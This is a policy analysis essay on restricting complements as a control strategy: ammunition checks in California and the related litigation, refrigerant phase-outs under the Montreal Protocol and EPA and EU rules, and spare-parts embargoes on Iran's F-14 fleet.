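Seattle's experience suggests that a local tax can push many sales out of a city. In 2016, Seattle began taxing sales of guns at $25 each and ammunition at up to 5 cents per round. Officials expected to raise $300,000 to $500,000 a year but collected only a little over $100,000 in the first year. The forecast may have been too high, but one of the larger dealers did move out of the city because of the tax.

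State borders are also easy to cross. Neighbouring Nevada and Arizona do not check ammunition buyers. A California resident who brings ammunition into the state without using a vendor commits an infraction on the first offence, the same class of offence as a parking ticket.

Some evidence suggests that purchases in Nevada affect violence in California. *In-State and Interstate Associations Between Gun Shows and Firearm Deaths and Injuries* (Matthay, Galin and colleagues, 2017) examined hundreds of gun shows held between 2005 and 2013. It compared rates of gun deaths and injuries in nearby parts of California during the two weeks before and after each show. The rate rose by about 70% after shows in Nevada but did not rise after shows in California, where the rules were stricter. Visitors could buy both guns and ammunition at these shows, and the study could not show which accounted for the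 increase.

#### Effects on shootings

Nobody knows whether ammunition checks reduce shootings. *Firearm Legislation and Firearm Mortality in the USA* (Kalesan, Mobily and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known estimate, based on comparing the laws of all 50 states with their gun death rates in 2010. It projected that background checks for ammunition buyers, if applied nationally, would cut the rate from 10.35 to 1.99 deaths per 100,000 people. That 81% fall isn't believable, because most American gun deaths are suicides, and many of the people who die this way already have ammunition at home. The study compared 25 kinds of law across only 50 states, very few of which regulated ammunition buyers, so the estimated effect could easily reflect other differences between those states and the rest.

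A better study would follow shootings in California before and after the ammunition checks began in July 2019 and compare them with shootings in similar places that made no change. No published study appears to have done this. It would be difficult because the pandemic began eight months later and gun violence then rose across the country.

The pandemic also caused an unplanned ammunition shortage. Gun sales surged in 2020, shops ran out of popular cartridges, and the price of 9 mm ammunition roughly tripled. The national gun homicide rate rose by about 35% that year. Many other things changed at the same time, so this doesn't show that scarcity has no effect. But if the shortage reduced shootings at all, it didn't reduce them enough to prevent one of the largest increases on record.

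### How few rounds a shooting takes

Part of the explanation is that shootings use very little ammunition. *Impact of Handgun Types on Gun Assault Outcomes* (Reedy and Koper, 2003) examined police files on handgun attacks in Jersey City, New Jersey, from the 1990s. Attackers with semi-automatic pistols fired an average of 3.2 to 3.7 rounds, and those with revolvers fired 2.3 to 2.6. The averages are probably higher now because magazines hold more and devices that turn a pistol into a machine gun have spread quickly. The number of converted pistols recovered in crimes rose by 784% between 2019 and 2023, according to federal figures in Jefferson Public Radio's *Can California protect its gun control laws?* (2026).

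On the generous assumption that Americans commit 100,000 shootings a year and fire ten rounds in each, shootings use 1 million rounds a year. Most trade estimates of annual American ammunition sales are between 8 and 12 billion rounds. At 10 billion, shootings account for one round in every 10,000 sold. If there were ten times as many shootings, counting those in which nobody was hit, they would still account for only one in 1,000.

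Moynihan's argument fails here because criminals need so little ammunition. A four-year supply is four years of ordinary shooting, nearly all of it at targets and animals. At the rate assumed above, the same supply would last criminals 40,000 years if they could get it all, though most owners would never sell to them and no cartridge lasts that long. In the reserve formula, each user's need matters as much as the amount stored, and one 50-round box is enough for five shootings.

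Sport shooters use far more. Kim Rhode, an American who has won three Olympic gold medals for shooting, has said she fires 500 to 1,000 rounds on a training day. Those 500 rounds would be enough for 50 shootings at ten rounds each. Even a ration of 100 rounds a year, which would end her sport, would be enough for ten shootings. Suicide, which accounts for more than half of American gun deaths, normally takes a single round.

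A tax has the same problem. California's 11% tax adds about 5.5 cents to the price of a 50-cent cartridge. Someone who fires ten rounds in a crime pays an extra 55 cents, while a target shooter who uses 5,000 rounds a year pays $275. The tax can still raise money for violence prevention, which is California's stated purpose.

Some mass shooters are an exception because they buy in bulk. Before attacking a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, in 2012, James Holmes bought more than 6,000 rounds online. A system that flagged large orders might have alerted the police to him, but it would also have flagged thousands of competitive shooters. He would probably have passed a background check, since he had no criminal record. He fired only 76 rounds in the cinema, and he could have bought that many in one visit to a shop.

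Home-made ammunition also weakens ammunition controls, though probably not by much at present. Many hobbyists already assemble their own cartridges, often reusing spent cases, which is a form of recovery. California's checks cover finished cartridges but not their components. Assembly takes equipment and time, so few people who need only a handful of rounds would bother while a friend can still buy them a box. Home-made ammunition would matter more if the government tried to make ammunition scarce for everyone.

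A later section makes the same comparison for computing by asking how much of it a harmful act requires.

### Armed groups need a steady supply

A militia needs far more ammunition. An American infantryman typically carries 210 rifle rounds into combat. If 1,000 fighters each fired that amount once a week, they would need about 11 million rounds a year, roughly ten times the total estimated above for all shootings in the United States. The cartridges would weigh about 180 tonnes. A supply of that size requires lorries, warehouses and a regular source, all of which an opponent can look for.

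Ammunition shortages have interrupted this kind of fighting. In June and July 2003, rebels attacked Monrovia, the capital of Liberia, several times. *Weapons Sanctions, Military Supplies, and Human Suffering* (Human Rights Watch, 2003) reported that the rebels pulled back when they ran short of ammunition, then attacked again after fresh supplies arrived through neighbouring Guinea. The United Nations had already banned arms deliveries to Liberia. The embargo might have worked because the rebels depended on resupply, but the support of Guinea's government was enough to defeat it.

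Leakage can also come from a government's own stores, which inspectors would miss if they watched only smugglers. In *Blowback*, a Small Arms Survey study, Bevan (2008) compared the factory marks on cartridges held by herders in a district of northern Kenya with those on police ammunition. He concluded that the Kenyan police had supplied almost half of the illegal ammunition in the district, largely so that herders could defend themselves against raids from across the border.

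Unlike American gun criminals, an armed group uses up its reserve of ammunition quickly and needs far more than a hunter or farmer in the same area. So whether an embargo against the group works depends mostly on the suppliers, who are often governments with their own reasons to keep the fighting going.

### Rhode v. Bonta

California's law also faces a constitutional challenge. In 2018 Kim Rhode, several ammunition dealers and the California Rifle & Pistol Association sued the state's attorney general, now Rob Bonta. Benitez, the trial judge, ruled against the law in January 2024. JURIST's *US appeals court overrules decision blocking California ammunition background check law* (2024) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, voted 2–1 the following Monday to let enforcement resume, less than a week after the checks had stopped.

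The dispute depends largely on *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*, a 2022 Supreme Court decision that changed how judges assess gun laws. Judges first ask whether the text of the Second Amendment covers what a law restricts. If it does, the government must show that the law fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation. A footnote in *Bruen* indicates that states may usually require a licence to carry a gun if they grant it to everyone who meets objective standards. A licensing system can still be unlawful if the state abuses it, for example by imposing long waits or high fees.

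On 24 July 2025 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 against California. Ikuta wrote for the majority that the right to keep a gun includes the right to keep one that works, and that a check before every purchase meaningfully constrains that right. The majority found that the historical laws California cited were too different from the checks or came from the wrong period. Ikuta also distinguished the checks from the licences in the *Bruen* footnote.

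Judge Jay Bybee dissented, arguing that a small fee and a very short delay were not a meaningful constraint, so the court did not need to examine the history. He also thought the checks resembled the objective licensing systems that the Supreme Court had treated as lawful.

The two opinions describe different buyers. Those whose records match pay $1 and usually leave with the ammunition, which supports Bybee. The challengers' case rests on buyers whose records do not match, who may pay $19, wait most of a week and then face the same problem at the next purchase. This happens more than occasionally. The Times of San Diego reports that Benitez called the 11% refusal rate "too high". California could keep the checks and remove much of this objection by correcting its records or making approvals last longer.

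The state and its allies can point to the 191 armed and prohibited people stopped in 2024 as evidence of the law's benefits. John Donohue of Stanford Law School said the law made sense because of the large number of stolen guns, according to CBS News' *Federal court strikes down California ammo background checks, sparking gun safety debate* (2025). Thieves avoid the background check on a gun purchase, but they still need ammunition. The challengers can answer that 191 is a tiny fraction of more than a million checks, and that a thief can send somebody else to the shop. Under *Bruen*, however, a court does not weigh a gun law's benefits against its burdens, so even a good study showing fewer shootings might not persuade a court to uphold the checks.

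Chuck Michel, the association's president and lawyer, also argued in a statement Fortune quoted that "a firearm cannot be effective without the ammunition to make it operable". A regulator would give the same reason for controlling ammunition. The more a gun depends on its cartridges, the more a restriction on cartridges looks to a court like a restriction on guns. In the United States, the first of the seven conditions is therefore also the basis of the strongest legal objection.

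On 1 December 2025 the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. The order by Murguia (2025), the court's chief judge, vacated the panel's July opinion, so it no longer has legal force. Eleven judges heard the case on 25 March 2026 and were divided over the licensing footnote, according to Bloomberg Law's *California’s Ammo Background Check Law Divides Appeals Court* (2026). The checks stayed in force throughout. California was still waiting for a decision in July 2026, and none appears to have followed.

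A ruling in another case has probably improved the state's chances. On 22 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit voted 6–5 to uphold two Hawaiian rules for gun buyers. One cancels a handgun permit not used within 30 days, and the other requires owners to bring certain newly acquired guns to the police for inspection. The majority held that objective licensing rules are presumptively constitutional unless a state abuses them, according to RedState's *New* (2026), a report on a conservative news site. The dissenters replied that the *Bruen* footnote concerned carrying guns in public, not acquiring them.

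Gun-rights supporters object that this approach reverses the burden of proof. In *Ninth Circuit Reverses Course, Upholds Hawaii's Bizarre Gun Purchasing Restrictions*, Edwards (2026) cites a Supreme Court decision earlier that year against Hawaii's limits on carrying guns on private property. He reads the decision as requiring the state to use history to justify such rules. California maintains that the decision did not change the footnote.

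The Hawaiian case doesn't settle the Californian one. The Ninth Circuit draws most of the eleven judges by lot for each case, so a 6–5 vote could go the other way, and people get handgun permits much less often than they buy ammunition. But if the judges in *Rhode* adopt the same approach, the challengers will have to prove that California runs its checks abusively, and their best evidence will be the number of eligible buyers the state turns away.

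## Refrigerant for cooling equipment already installed

The refrigerant in an air conditioner evaporates indoors, absorbing heat, and a compressor then squeezes the vapour so that it condenses outdoors and releases the heat. Refrigerant leaks out as vibration loosens joints and copper pipes corrode. Technicians also usually lose some when they empty the circuit to replace a failed compressor or coil. A machine that is short of refrigerant cools poorly, runs for longer and may eventually ruin its compressor. Leakage varies even between identical machines, and one may run for 15 years on its original charge while another needs topping up every summer.

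### Why the controls fall on production

A government restricts cartridges to influence what people do with guns, but with CFCs the refrigerant itself does the harm. When it escapes, it drifts up to the stratosphere and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. Nearly every kilogram that factories make will eventually escape unless somebody destroys it, so a limit on production also limits the damage. An owner who keeps an old machine running on used refrigerant does not add to the total produced.

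The Montreal Protocol limits each country's production and its "consumption", defined as production plus imports minus exports. Used refrigerant that a technician recovers and puts into another machine does not count toward either limit. These limits made the treaty practical to enforce because a few dozen chemical plants made nearly all the world's CFCs, whereas hundreds of millions of people owned a refrigerator, a car or a building that contained them.

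As CFCs disappeared, manufacturers relied more on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone. In 1992 the treaty's members agreed to phase those out too. Under the later schedule, summarised in a rule by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2009), industrialised countries would end general production and import by 2020, with a small amount allowed until 2030 for servicing existing appliances. Within that schedule, EPA took a "worst-first" approach, restricting the most damaging chemicals first and ending their use in new equipment before their use in repairs.

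EPA's *Analysis of the U.S. Hydrofluorocarbon Reclamation Market* (2024) states that the agency always intended a smooth transition, including not stranding equipment that still had useful life. American owners therefore never had to give up or convert a machine, but they did have to find refrigerant for it.

In 2000, four years after CFC production ended, American companies cleaned and resold about 1.7 million pounds of CFC-12, the refrigerant in older cars, and 1.5 million pounds of CFC-11, common in the large chillers that cool office buildings. By 2022, the CFC-12 figure had fallen by 96% but the CFC-11 figure by only 79%, according to EPA's *Refrigerant Reclamation Summary 2000-2022* (2023). Chillers last longer than cars, and some were evidently still running 26 years after production ended.

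### R-22 in the United States

R-22 (HCFC-22) was the usual refrigerant in American home air conditioners for decades. From 2010, manufacturers could no longer put new R-22 into new equipment, and companies could produce or import it only to service equipment made before that year.

The rule left a gap that let the owner of an R-22 system replace a broken outdoor unit, which contains the compressor, with a new one designed for R-22. Manufacturers sold these units without refrigerant, and technicians filled them on site. EPA's *Homeowners and Consumers* still describes such replacements as lawful. An owner could therefore renew the most expensive part of an old system and remain dependent on R-22 for another decade or more.

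The supply of new R-22 then fell in steps. EPA issued allowances, each permitting a company to make or import a set amount. These totaled 62.8 million pounds in 2013 and 51 million in 2014, according to *EPA Proposes Final R-22 Phaseout Timeline* in the trade magazine ACHR News. EPA first proposed 30 million for 2015 but settled on 22 million, falling in equal steps to zero on 1 January 2020, according to the wholesaler RSD's bulletin *Changing State of Refrigerants* (2014).

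Used refrigerant became the other source. A technician may clean recovered R-22 and return it to equipment belonging to the same owner. Before it can be sold to anyone else, a certified company must purify it to the standard for new refrigerant, a process called reclamation. The table combines the allowances with the amounts these companies reported to EPA. The allowances for 2016 to 2019 are calculated from the equal steps.

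| Year | New R-22 allowed (million lb) | Reclaimed R-22 (million lb) | Total (million lb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 62.8 | 8.7 | 71.5 |
| 2014 | 51.0 | 7.8 | 58.8 |
| 2015 | 22.0 | 7.8 | 29.8 |
| 2016 | 17.6 | 9.4 | 27.0 |
| 2017 | 13.2 | 8.7 | 21.9 |
| 2018 | 8.8 | 8.0 | 16.8 |
| 2019 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 12.2 |
| 2020 | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 2022 | 0 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

The total fell by 88% between 2014 and 2020, and reclamation did not grow to make up the difference, but there was no general shortage. In the spring of 2020, the president of Golden Refrigerant, a reclamation company, told ACHR News that he knew of no wholesaler that could not stock R-22 for the season and that demand had been weak the year before.

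Stored refrigerant must have made up much of the difference. Nobody knows how much there was, because companies did not have to report it. It seems to have lasted until the early 2020s. EPA reported that by 2024 too little unused R-22 remained for reclamation companies to blend with recovered gas, and the R-22 they supplied came entirely from used refrigerant.

#### Prices peaked before the ban

A distributor in Illinois charged $5.50 per pound for R-22 in 2015, $11 in 2016 and 2017, and $7 in 2018, according to Klettke (2018), an article that Hudson Technologies, a large reclamation company, circulates. The trade blog RefrigerantHQ reported a sharper swing. Its *2019 R-22 Refrigerant Pricing Predictions* puts a 30-pound cylinder at more than $700 in the summer of 2017, or over $23 per pound, and its *R-22 And The 2020 Year Gamble* puts one at about $330 the following June. The two sets of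 prices probably reflect sales to different kinds of buyer, but in both, the price peaked by 2017, more than two years before production ended.

The blog attributes the peak to distributors and contractors who bought as much as they could before the ban, expecting the price to keep rising. Owners needed less than these buyers had guessed, so the price fell and some of the buyers lost money. Hoarding had made refrigerant scarce earlier, but it left more for the years when new supply was smallest. A regulator who took the 2017 price as a sign that the stock was about to fail would have been badly misled.

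Higher prices increased recovery only a little. In 2012, after EPA had cut that year's allowance by about 45%, Hudson Technologies told investors that higher prices would give contractors a reason to return used gas. Reclamation rose by 13% that year and by 20% in 2016, when the Illinois price doubled, but it fell in 2017 and has declined since. Contractors gain little by spending an extra half hour recovering a few pounds from a home air conditioner, and many have probably released the gas illegally instead.

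#### How much R-22 equipment still runs

EPA estimates that American cooling equipment contained 1.1 million tonnes of refrigerant in 2022 and that 14% of this, about 154,000 tonnes (340 million pounds), was R-22. Roughly 135 million pounds of the R-22 was in homes and small commercial buildings. At 8 pounds per system, which is typical for a house, that would fill about 17 million systems, but the true number of systems is probably lower because commercial ones hold more.

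Reclaimed R-22 amounted to 1.7% of this installed quantity in 2022. If the machines had lost 5% of their refrigerant that year, replacing it would have taken 17 million pounds, about three times what reclamation supplied. Under the reserve formula, the difference would have had to come from storage. Some of it may have come from recovery not included in the figures, such as a supermarket chain moving R-22 from a closed shop to an open one. Many owners of leaking machines may also have stopped buying R-22. Or there may be fewer machines than EPA estimates, since the agency calculates the installed quantity from a model rather than counting equipment.

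### How owners responded

Owners of large systems had the best reason to fix leaks. A supermarket that lost 800 pounds a year would have paid $4,400 to replace it at the 2015 Illinois price and about $18,700 at the blog's 2017 price. For a household that lost 2 pounds, the same price rise would have added about $36, before the contractor's markup. Since 2019, federal law has also required owners of systems with at least 50 pounds of an ozone-depleting refrigerant to repair leaks if the system loses more than 10% of its refrigerant a year in air conditioning, 20% in shops or 30% in industry. Home systems are far too small for the rule to apply.

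Converting a machine to another refrigerant was harder than some sellers implied. EPA warns that R-22 has no "drop-in" replacement, because the alternatives do not work well unless a technician changes some components. It also says that technicians who repair a leak will usually refill the system with R-22. Conversion made most sense for a supermarket or factory, where one job could cut annual demand for R-22 by thousands of pounds and the owner could spread the engineering cost over many shops.

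Owners who converted their equipment to another refrigerant also freed up R-22 that could keep other owners' systems running longer. A supermarket that converts may free up 3,000 pounds, enough to top up 1,500 homes that need 2 pounds each. Golden Refrigerant's president called this a self-correcting market, in which scarcity raises the price, more owners switch, and their old refrigerant returns to the companies that reclaim it. Some businesses stored the R-22 from their converted systems with a reclamation company and used it to service the systems they had not converted.

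But conversion also contaminated the supply. Technicians sometimes topped up R-22 systems with a substitute or used one cylinder for several jobs, which left mixtures that are costly to separate. Reclamation companies received about 221,000 pounds of mixed refrigerant in 2015 and 975,000 pounds in 2018. Some sellers also marketed propane-based substitutes as "R-22a", which EPA warns can burn or explode in a machine without the right safety features.

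Replacing the whole system was the most expensive response, at several thousand dollars for a house. It made sense when an old machine had both a large leak and another serious fault. The price of R-22 might then persuade the owner to replace the machine, but they would probably have done so within a few years anyway. For a system with a small leak, paying more for R-22 was nearly always cheaper. Many owners had sound systems that needed no refrigerant.

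#### How much early retirement the limit caused

No study appears to have measured how many R-22 machines owners retired because of the supply limit. EPA's figures for installed refrigerant cannot be used to estimate this number, because they come from a model that retires machines based on an assumed typical lifetime for each kind of equipment. The figures would be much the same even if high prices had led owners to replace machines early.

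The ban on new R-22 equipment was enough to phase out most of the stock through normal wear, because manufacturers could not supply new R-22 machines to replace those that wore out. If air conditioners fail at a steady rate between the ages of 10 and 20, with an average life of 15 years, and the stock in 2010 contained machines of every age, only about 16% of those machines would still have been running at the end of 2022, even with unlimited cheap R-22.

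The supply limit could have affected the remaining 16% and brought some of the other retirements forward. It probably did so for leaky supermarket systems and for home systems already near the end of their lives. Prices fell in the two years before the ban, wholesalers still had stock afterwards, and demand was soft. None of this suggests that millions of owners had to give up working machines. The limit probably caused a modest amount of early retirement, and most of the decline would probably have happened without it.

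The control met EPA's aims. It greatly reduced R-22 production, while most people kept their air conditioners until they wore out. The same policy would have been a very slow way to stop the machines themselves. R-22 meets the condition that the product is useless without the complement, but a sealed machine can run for years without a refill. As people retired old machines, demand for refrigerant fell almost as fast as the law reduced supply.

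### The European Union's servicing bans

The European Union went further with R-22. It banned servicing with newly made HCFCs from 2010 and with reclaimed HCFCs from 2015. A machine that held its charge could keep running, but once it needed a refill, the owner had to convert or replace it, however much R-22 was in storage.

The EU later applied a similar rule to some hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced HCFCs in much new equipment. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but many trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. Regulators compare them by global warming potential (GWP), the warming that a kilogram of gas causes over 100 years relative to a kilogram of carbon dioxide.

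Regulation 517/2014 banned the use of new refrigerant with a GWP of 2,500 or more to service larger refrigeration systems from 1 January 2020. The ban covers systems containing the equivalent of at least 40 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is only about 10 kg of R-404A, a common supermarket refrigerant with a GWP of about 3,900. Owners may use reclaimed refrigerant until 2030, and military equipment and systems that cool products to below −50°C are exempt. A 2024 regulation extended the ban to smaller refrigeration systems from 2025 and to air conditioners and heat pumps from 2026, again with temporary exceptions for reclaimed gas.

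Prices rose well before the first of these dates. The same 2014 regulation set a quota for HFC sales based on their warming effect, and the quota fell from 93% of the baseline in 2017 to 63% in 2018. The price of R-404A rose roughly tenfold between early 2017 and 2018, then fell back. The quota restricts R-404A most because the same allowance covers nearly three times as much of a refrigerant with a GWP of 1,400.

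Such refrigerants existed, and technicians could convert many R-404A systems to them with limited changes. The high price of R-404A and the coming ban gave supermarket owners good reasons to convert early. Under the quota alone, a rich owner whose system was hard to convert could outbid others for new gas, but the servicing ban left that owner only reclaimed gas, at whatever price it sold for. Because the ban was announced years in advance, owners also knew when they would no longer be able to use new R-404A in their machines, which they could not have learned from its price.

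The European approach therefore puts more pressure on the legacy stock, but it relies on a tolerable substitute, without which a servicing ban would have closed cold stores. Such a ban also requires compliance from many technicians working in private buildings, while a production limit requires it from only a handful of factories and importers.

### Smuggling and secret production

The price rise in Europe also attracted smugglers. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group in London, estimated from customs data that illegal HFC imports in 2018 equalled about 16% of the legal quota. The estimate is uncertain because the data contain errors and omit undeclared gas. Some sellers openly shipped more than their quota, because customs officers could not easily check it when a lorry arrived. Others brought in cylinders by car or van from neighbouring countries.

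A similar trade in CFCs took place in the 1990s. Developing countries could go on producing them until 2010, and Russia kept producing them after its own deadline. A smuggler could buy CFC-12 cheaply abroad and sell it in the United States, where the legal price included a federal tax that reached $5.35 per pound in 1995. By estimates from the time, smugglers brought 10,000 tonnes or more of CFCs into the country each year. Customs officials in Miami ranked CFCs second only to drugs in value as contraband.

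Smugglers exploited the exceptions that kept old equipment running. Used CFCs were easier to import than new ones, so some smugglers labelled new gas as recycled. Chemical tests cannot reliably distinguish clean reclaimed CFCs from new ones. Other smugglers declared their shipments as a permitted refrigerant or as goods in transit to another country. The trade faded as Russia ended production in 2000, other countries cut theirs, and cars that used CFCs were scrapped. The scrapping of these cars probably reduced smuggling as much as policing did.

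Refrigerant smuggling continues on a smaller scale in the United States. In 2024 federal prosecutors charged a San Diego man with driving refrigerants across the border from Mexico and selling them online. The cargo included HFCs and R-22, which had been banned four years earlier.

#### The CFC-11 surprise of 2018

The worst known breach involved production. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than expected. They calculated that emissions had increased by about 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012, or roughly a quarter, although governments were reporting almost no production. Leaks from old equipment and foam could not easily explain a sudden increase, so the team concluded that somebody was making CFC-11 again.

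Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan showed that a large part of the increase came from eastern China. In interviews with the Environmental Investigation Agency, Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam because it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternatives. China's government increased inspections and closed some production sites, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their earlier level.

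One encouraging aspect of the episode is that the gas escapes into the air, where scientists can measure it without permission from the factory that made it. Few other complements give regulators such an independent check. Air sampling can't show how many cartridges are being made in secret, for example. Even so, the extra emissions went on for several years before anyone reported them, and scientists needed another year to locate the main source. The condition that suppliers be few and visible can hold when a control begins but fail once scarcity makes a hidden factory profitable.

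#### What remains in machines and foam

Production limits also don't affect the chemicals already inside products, which scientists call banks. Manufacturers used CFC-11 to blow the bubbles in insulating foam, and much of it, probably more than a million tonnes worldwide, is still in the walls of buildings and old refrigerators. The foam releases this gas slowly over decades, and faster when a demolition crew breaks it up. Because foam needs no refills, a shortage of new CFC-11 has no effect on these emissions.

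Megan Lickley and colleagues estimated in 2020 that CFC banks were larger than earlier assessments had assumed. They calculated that if all the gas escaped, it would delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by about six years and cause as much warming as some 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Preventing this would mean collecting and destroying the gas, which conflicts with reclaiming it to keep old machines running.

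### American rules for HFCs

The United States is now repeating the process with HFCs. A 2020 law, the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, directs EPA to cut their production and import by 85% by 2036. The limit on new supply has been 60% of the baseline since January 2024 and will fall to 30% in 2029. Owners may again keep their machines. *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power* (Kurt, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined in June 2026 to hear a challenge to the programme, leaving in place a ruling in EPA's favour.

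This time EPA also tried to manage the legacy stock directly. Since January 2026, its October 2024 rule has required owners to repair serious leaks in most systems with 15 pounds or more of an HFC refrigerant. Home and light commercial air conditioning is exempt. Refrigeration systems with at least 1,500 pounds also need automatic leak detectors. Climate Control News' *EPA's Final HFC Rule* gives the deadlines for the detectors as 2026 for new systems and 2027 for existing ones. EPA expected these measures to save operators about $19.5 million in refrigerant in 2026.

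The same rule is meant to create a market for used gas. Refrigerant sold as reclaimed may contain no more than 15% new HFC, which stops companies from selling mostly new gas as reclaimed. From 2029, technicians must use reclaimed HFCs to service supermarket systems, refrigerated transport and commercial ice makers.

The supply of reclaimed HFCs will have to grow quickly to meet this duty. EPA expects these three uses to need 26.8 million pounds in 2029, but companies reclaimed only 9.1 million pounds of all HFCs in 2023. Reclamation grew 40% in 2022 and 20% in 2023. EPA projects a total of about 20 million pounds in 2029 if it keeps rising by the same number of pounds each year, and about 40 million if it keeps rising by the same percentage. EPA considers faster growth more likely because the law creates demand, and it calculates that technicians could recover up to 78 million pounds. The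 experience with R-22 is a reason to be less confident, because a doubled price brought in only a fifth more.

#### The changes of 2025 and 2026

A separate 2023 rule limits the GWP of refrigerants in new equipment. Starting in January 2025, it barred manufacturers from making home air conditioners that use R-410A, the HFC mixture that had replaced R-22, and it set a later deadline for installing units already made. EPA said in March 2025 that it would reconsider the rule, and it issued changes in May 2026.

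According to EPA (2026), contractors may continue to install home and light commercial systems made or imported before 2025, which the agency estimates to number in the tens or even hundreds of thousands. The agency also delayed several deadlines for supermarkets and chip factories, and it claims that the changes will save more than $900 million. The final GWP limits have not changed, according to a law firm's analysis (Holland & Knight, 2026). The delay nonetheless grandfathers machines that had not yet been installed. Each may need R-410A into the 2040s, by which time new HFC supply will be at its lowest.

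EPA defended the changes by claiming that the original rule would have left families without air conditioning in the summer. It is hard to believe that families who already had air conditioning would have lost it, because the 2023 rule covered new equipment and let technicians keep servicing old machines. Higher prices for new systems are a more reasonable concern, especially for a household whose air conditioner has just failed.

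At the same time, EPA proposed to exempt refrigerated lorries and shipping containers from the leak repair requirement. EPA's *Regulatory Actions for Managing HFC Use and Reuse* describes this as correcting an error, because the agency had never intended to include them. EPA did not propose changing the 2024 rule's other requirements, but a legal summary on Mondaq reports that it plans to reconsider the rule more broadly later. Companies deciding whether to build reclamation plants for 2029 therefore do not know whether customers will still be required to buy their product.

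By July 2026, several state attorneys general and the Natural Resources Defense Council had sued to overturn the May changes, including the delays (Gray, 2026, *EPA Faces New Lawsuits Over HFC Refrigerant Rule Rollback*). Even if the plaintiffs win, contractors will already have installed some of the older systems, and the owners will be entitled to keep them.

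## Spare parts for military aircraft already delivered

A fighter aircraft needs thousands of different spare parts, often with only one factory making a given part, whereas an old air conditioner needs only refrigerant, and only when it leaks. Governments that export fighters also decide who may buy the parts, so they can keep some control over an aircraft for decades after delivering it.

A parts embargo can have three results. The owner may fly the aircraft less. The aircraft may keep flying but lose a function, such as radar or long-range missiles. Or the owner may make a political concession to get parts again. These results can occur separately. For example, an air force may have to stop most of its flying while its government concedes nothing.

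### How a fleet depends on parts

Mechanics replace some parts after a set number of flying hours, landings or years, and others when they fail or when an inspection finds damage. They throw away cheap items such as bearings and fuses, but send expensive ones such as hydraulic pumps and landing gear to a workshop, which repairs them and returns them to stock. A fleet therefore depends on test equipment and trained people as well as on deliveries of parts.

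The share of aircraft able to fly on a given day depends on how often they break down and how long repairs take. If a fighter flies for 30 days between faults and each repair takes 10 days, it is available 75% of the time. If the mechanics must also wait 20 days for a part, availability falls to 50%. Small gaps in supply also add up. If a fighter needs 100 parts to fly, and each works on 99.5% of days independently of the others, all 100 work on only about 61% of days.

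Mechanics can get round some shortages by taking parts from one aircraft to repair others, which they call cannibalisation. If five aircraft in a squadron of ten each lack a different part, stripping one of the five can repair the other four, so nine aircraft can fly instead of five. Stripping doesn't help if all five lack the same part.

Like refrigerant reclamation, stripping grounded aircraft for parts recovers a complement from units that no longer run, and it can sustain a small fleet for much longer than a large one. Suppose an air force has 70 fighters, each with one pump that wears out after five years of flying, and no outside supply of replacements. Keeping 40 fighters in service uses eight pumps a year, which the other 30 aircraft can supply for less than four years. Keeping 15 in service uses three a year, which the other 55 can supply for about 18 years. An embargo can therefore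 shrink a large fleet quickly but take much longer to ground the rest. The 18-year estimate is optimistic, because the recovered pumps are already partly worn and some other part may run out sooner.

### The US Navy's shortages without an embargo

Air forces run short of parts even when they can buy from every supplier. *Navy Inventory* (2001), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, examined the F-14 while the Navy was still flying it. The Navy calls an aircraft mission capable if it can perform at least one of its assigned missions.

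| Model | Mission capable, 1993 | Mission capable, 2000 | Not capable for lack of parts, 1993 | Not capable for lack of parts, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-14A | 58.0% | 67.8% | 16.1% | 7.5% |
| F-14B | 65.0% | 75.7% | 13.4% | 4.5% |
| F-14D | 58.1% | 72.3% | 16.8% | 7.6% |

In 1993, 42% of the U.S. Navy's F-14As, the model Iran bought, could not perform any mission. Missing parts accounted for only 16 percentage points, and other maintenance needs accounted for the remaining 26.

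Mechanics reported about 27 cannibalisations per 100 F-14 flight hours in 1993 and about 16 in 2000, when the rate for all Navy aircraft was about 9. A Navy study group thought that as many as half went unreported, so the true rates were probably higher. Cannibalisation takes at least twice the labour of a normal repair because mechanics work on two aircraft instead of one. It also hides shortages, since one grounded aircraft can supply parts to several others, making readiness figures look better than the stock of parts would suggest.

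GAO found that the Navy had underestimated its need for some parts and had trouble finding suppliers for others. The Navy had not bought a particular F-14 transmitter for at least ten years, and the only company willing to make it wanted an order for at least 100. The company that repaired one filter had stopped in the mid-1990s. In June 2000, the average wait for 229 outstanding F-14 orders was 185 days. Iran was maintaining the same ageing aircraft but could not legally buy parts from the manufacturer.

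### Iran's F-14s

The Shah of Iran ordered 80 F-14s in the 1970s, and the United States delivered 79 of them before the 1979 revolution. The sale included ten years of spare parts, according to Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026), a National Public Radio story. Iran therefore had a large reserve of parts when the embargo began.

American technicians left Iran during the revolution, and the new government considered selling its F-14s back. After Iranian students seized the US embassy in November 1979, President Jimmy Carter imposed sanctions, partly to keep F-14 parts out of Iran. In 1981 an Iranian trade agent asked the manufacturer, Grumman, for parts. Washington refused to license the sale, as The National Interest's *The F-14 Tomcat is the Backbone of the Iranian Air Force* recounts.

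The CIA memorandum *Iran* (May 1980) predicted that, at the rate they were deteriorating, few if any of Iran's F-14s would be airworthy after the end of that year. But much of the deterioration came from purges, poor maintenance and a lack of training, which the government could partly reverse once it had a reason to.

Iraq's invasion in September gave Iran a reason to get its F-14s flying. *Persian Cats*, an *Air & Space* article that draws on interviews with Iranian aircrew, reports that the government released imprisoned pilots and that about a dozen F-14s were patrolling the border within days of the first clashes. Farzin Nadimi, an analyst quoted by Michigan Public, says Iran used up its large stock of parts very quickly. It kept 20 to 30 F-14s operational during the war by stripping many of the others for parts.

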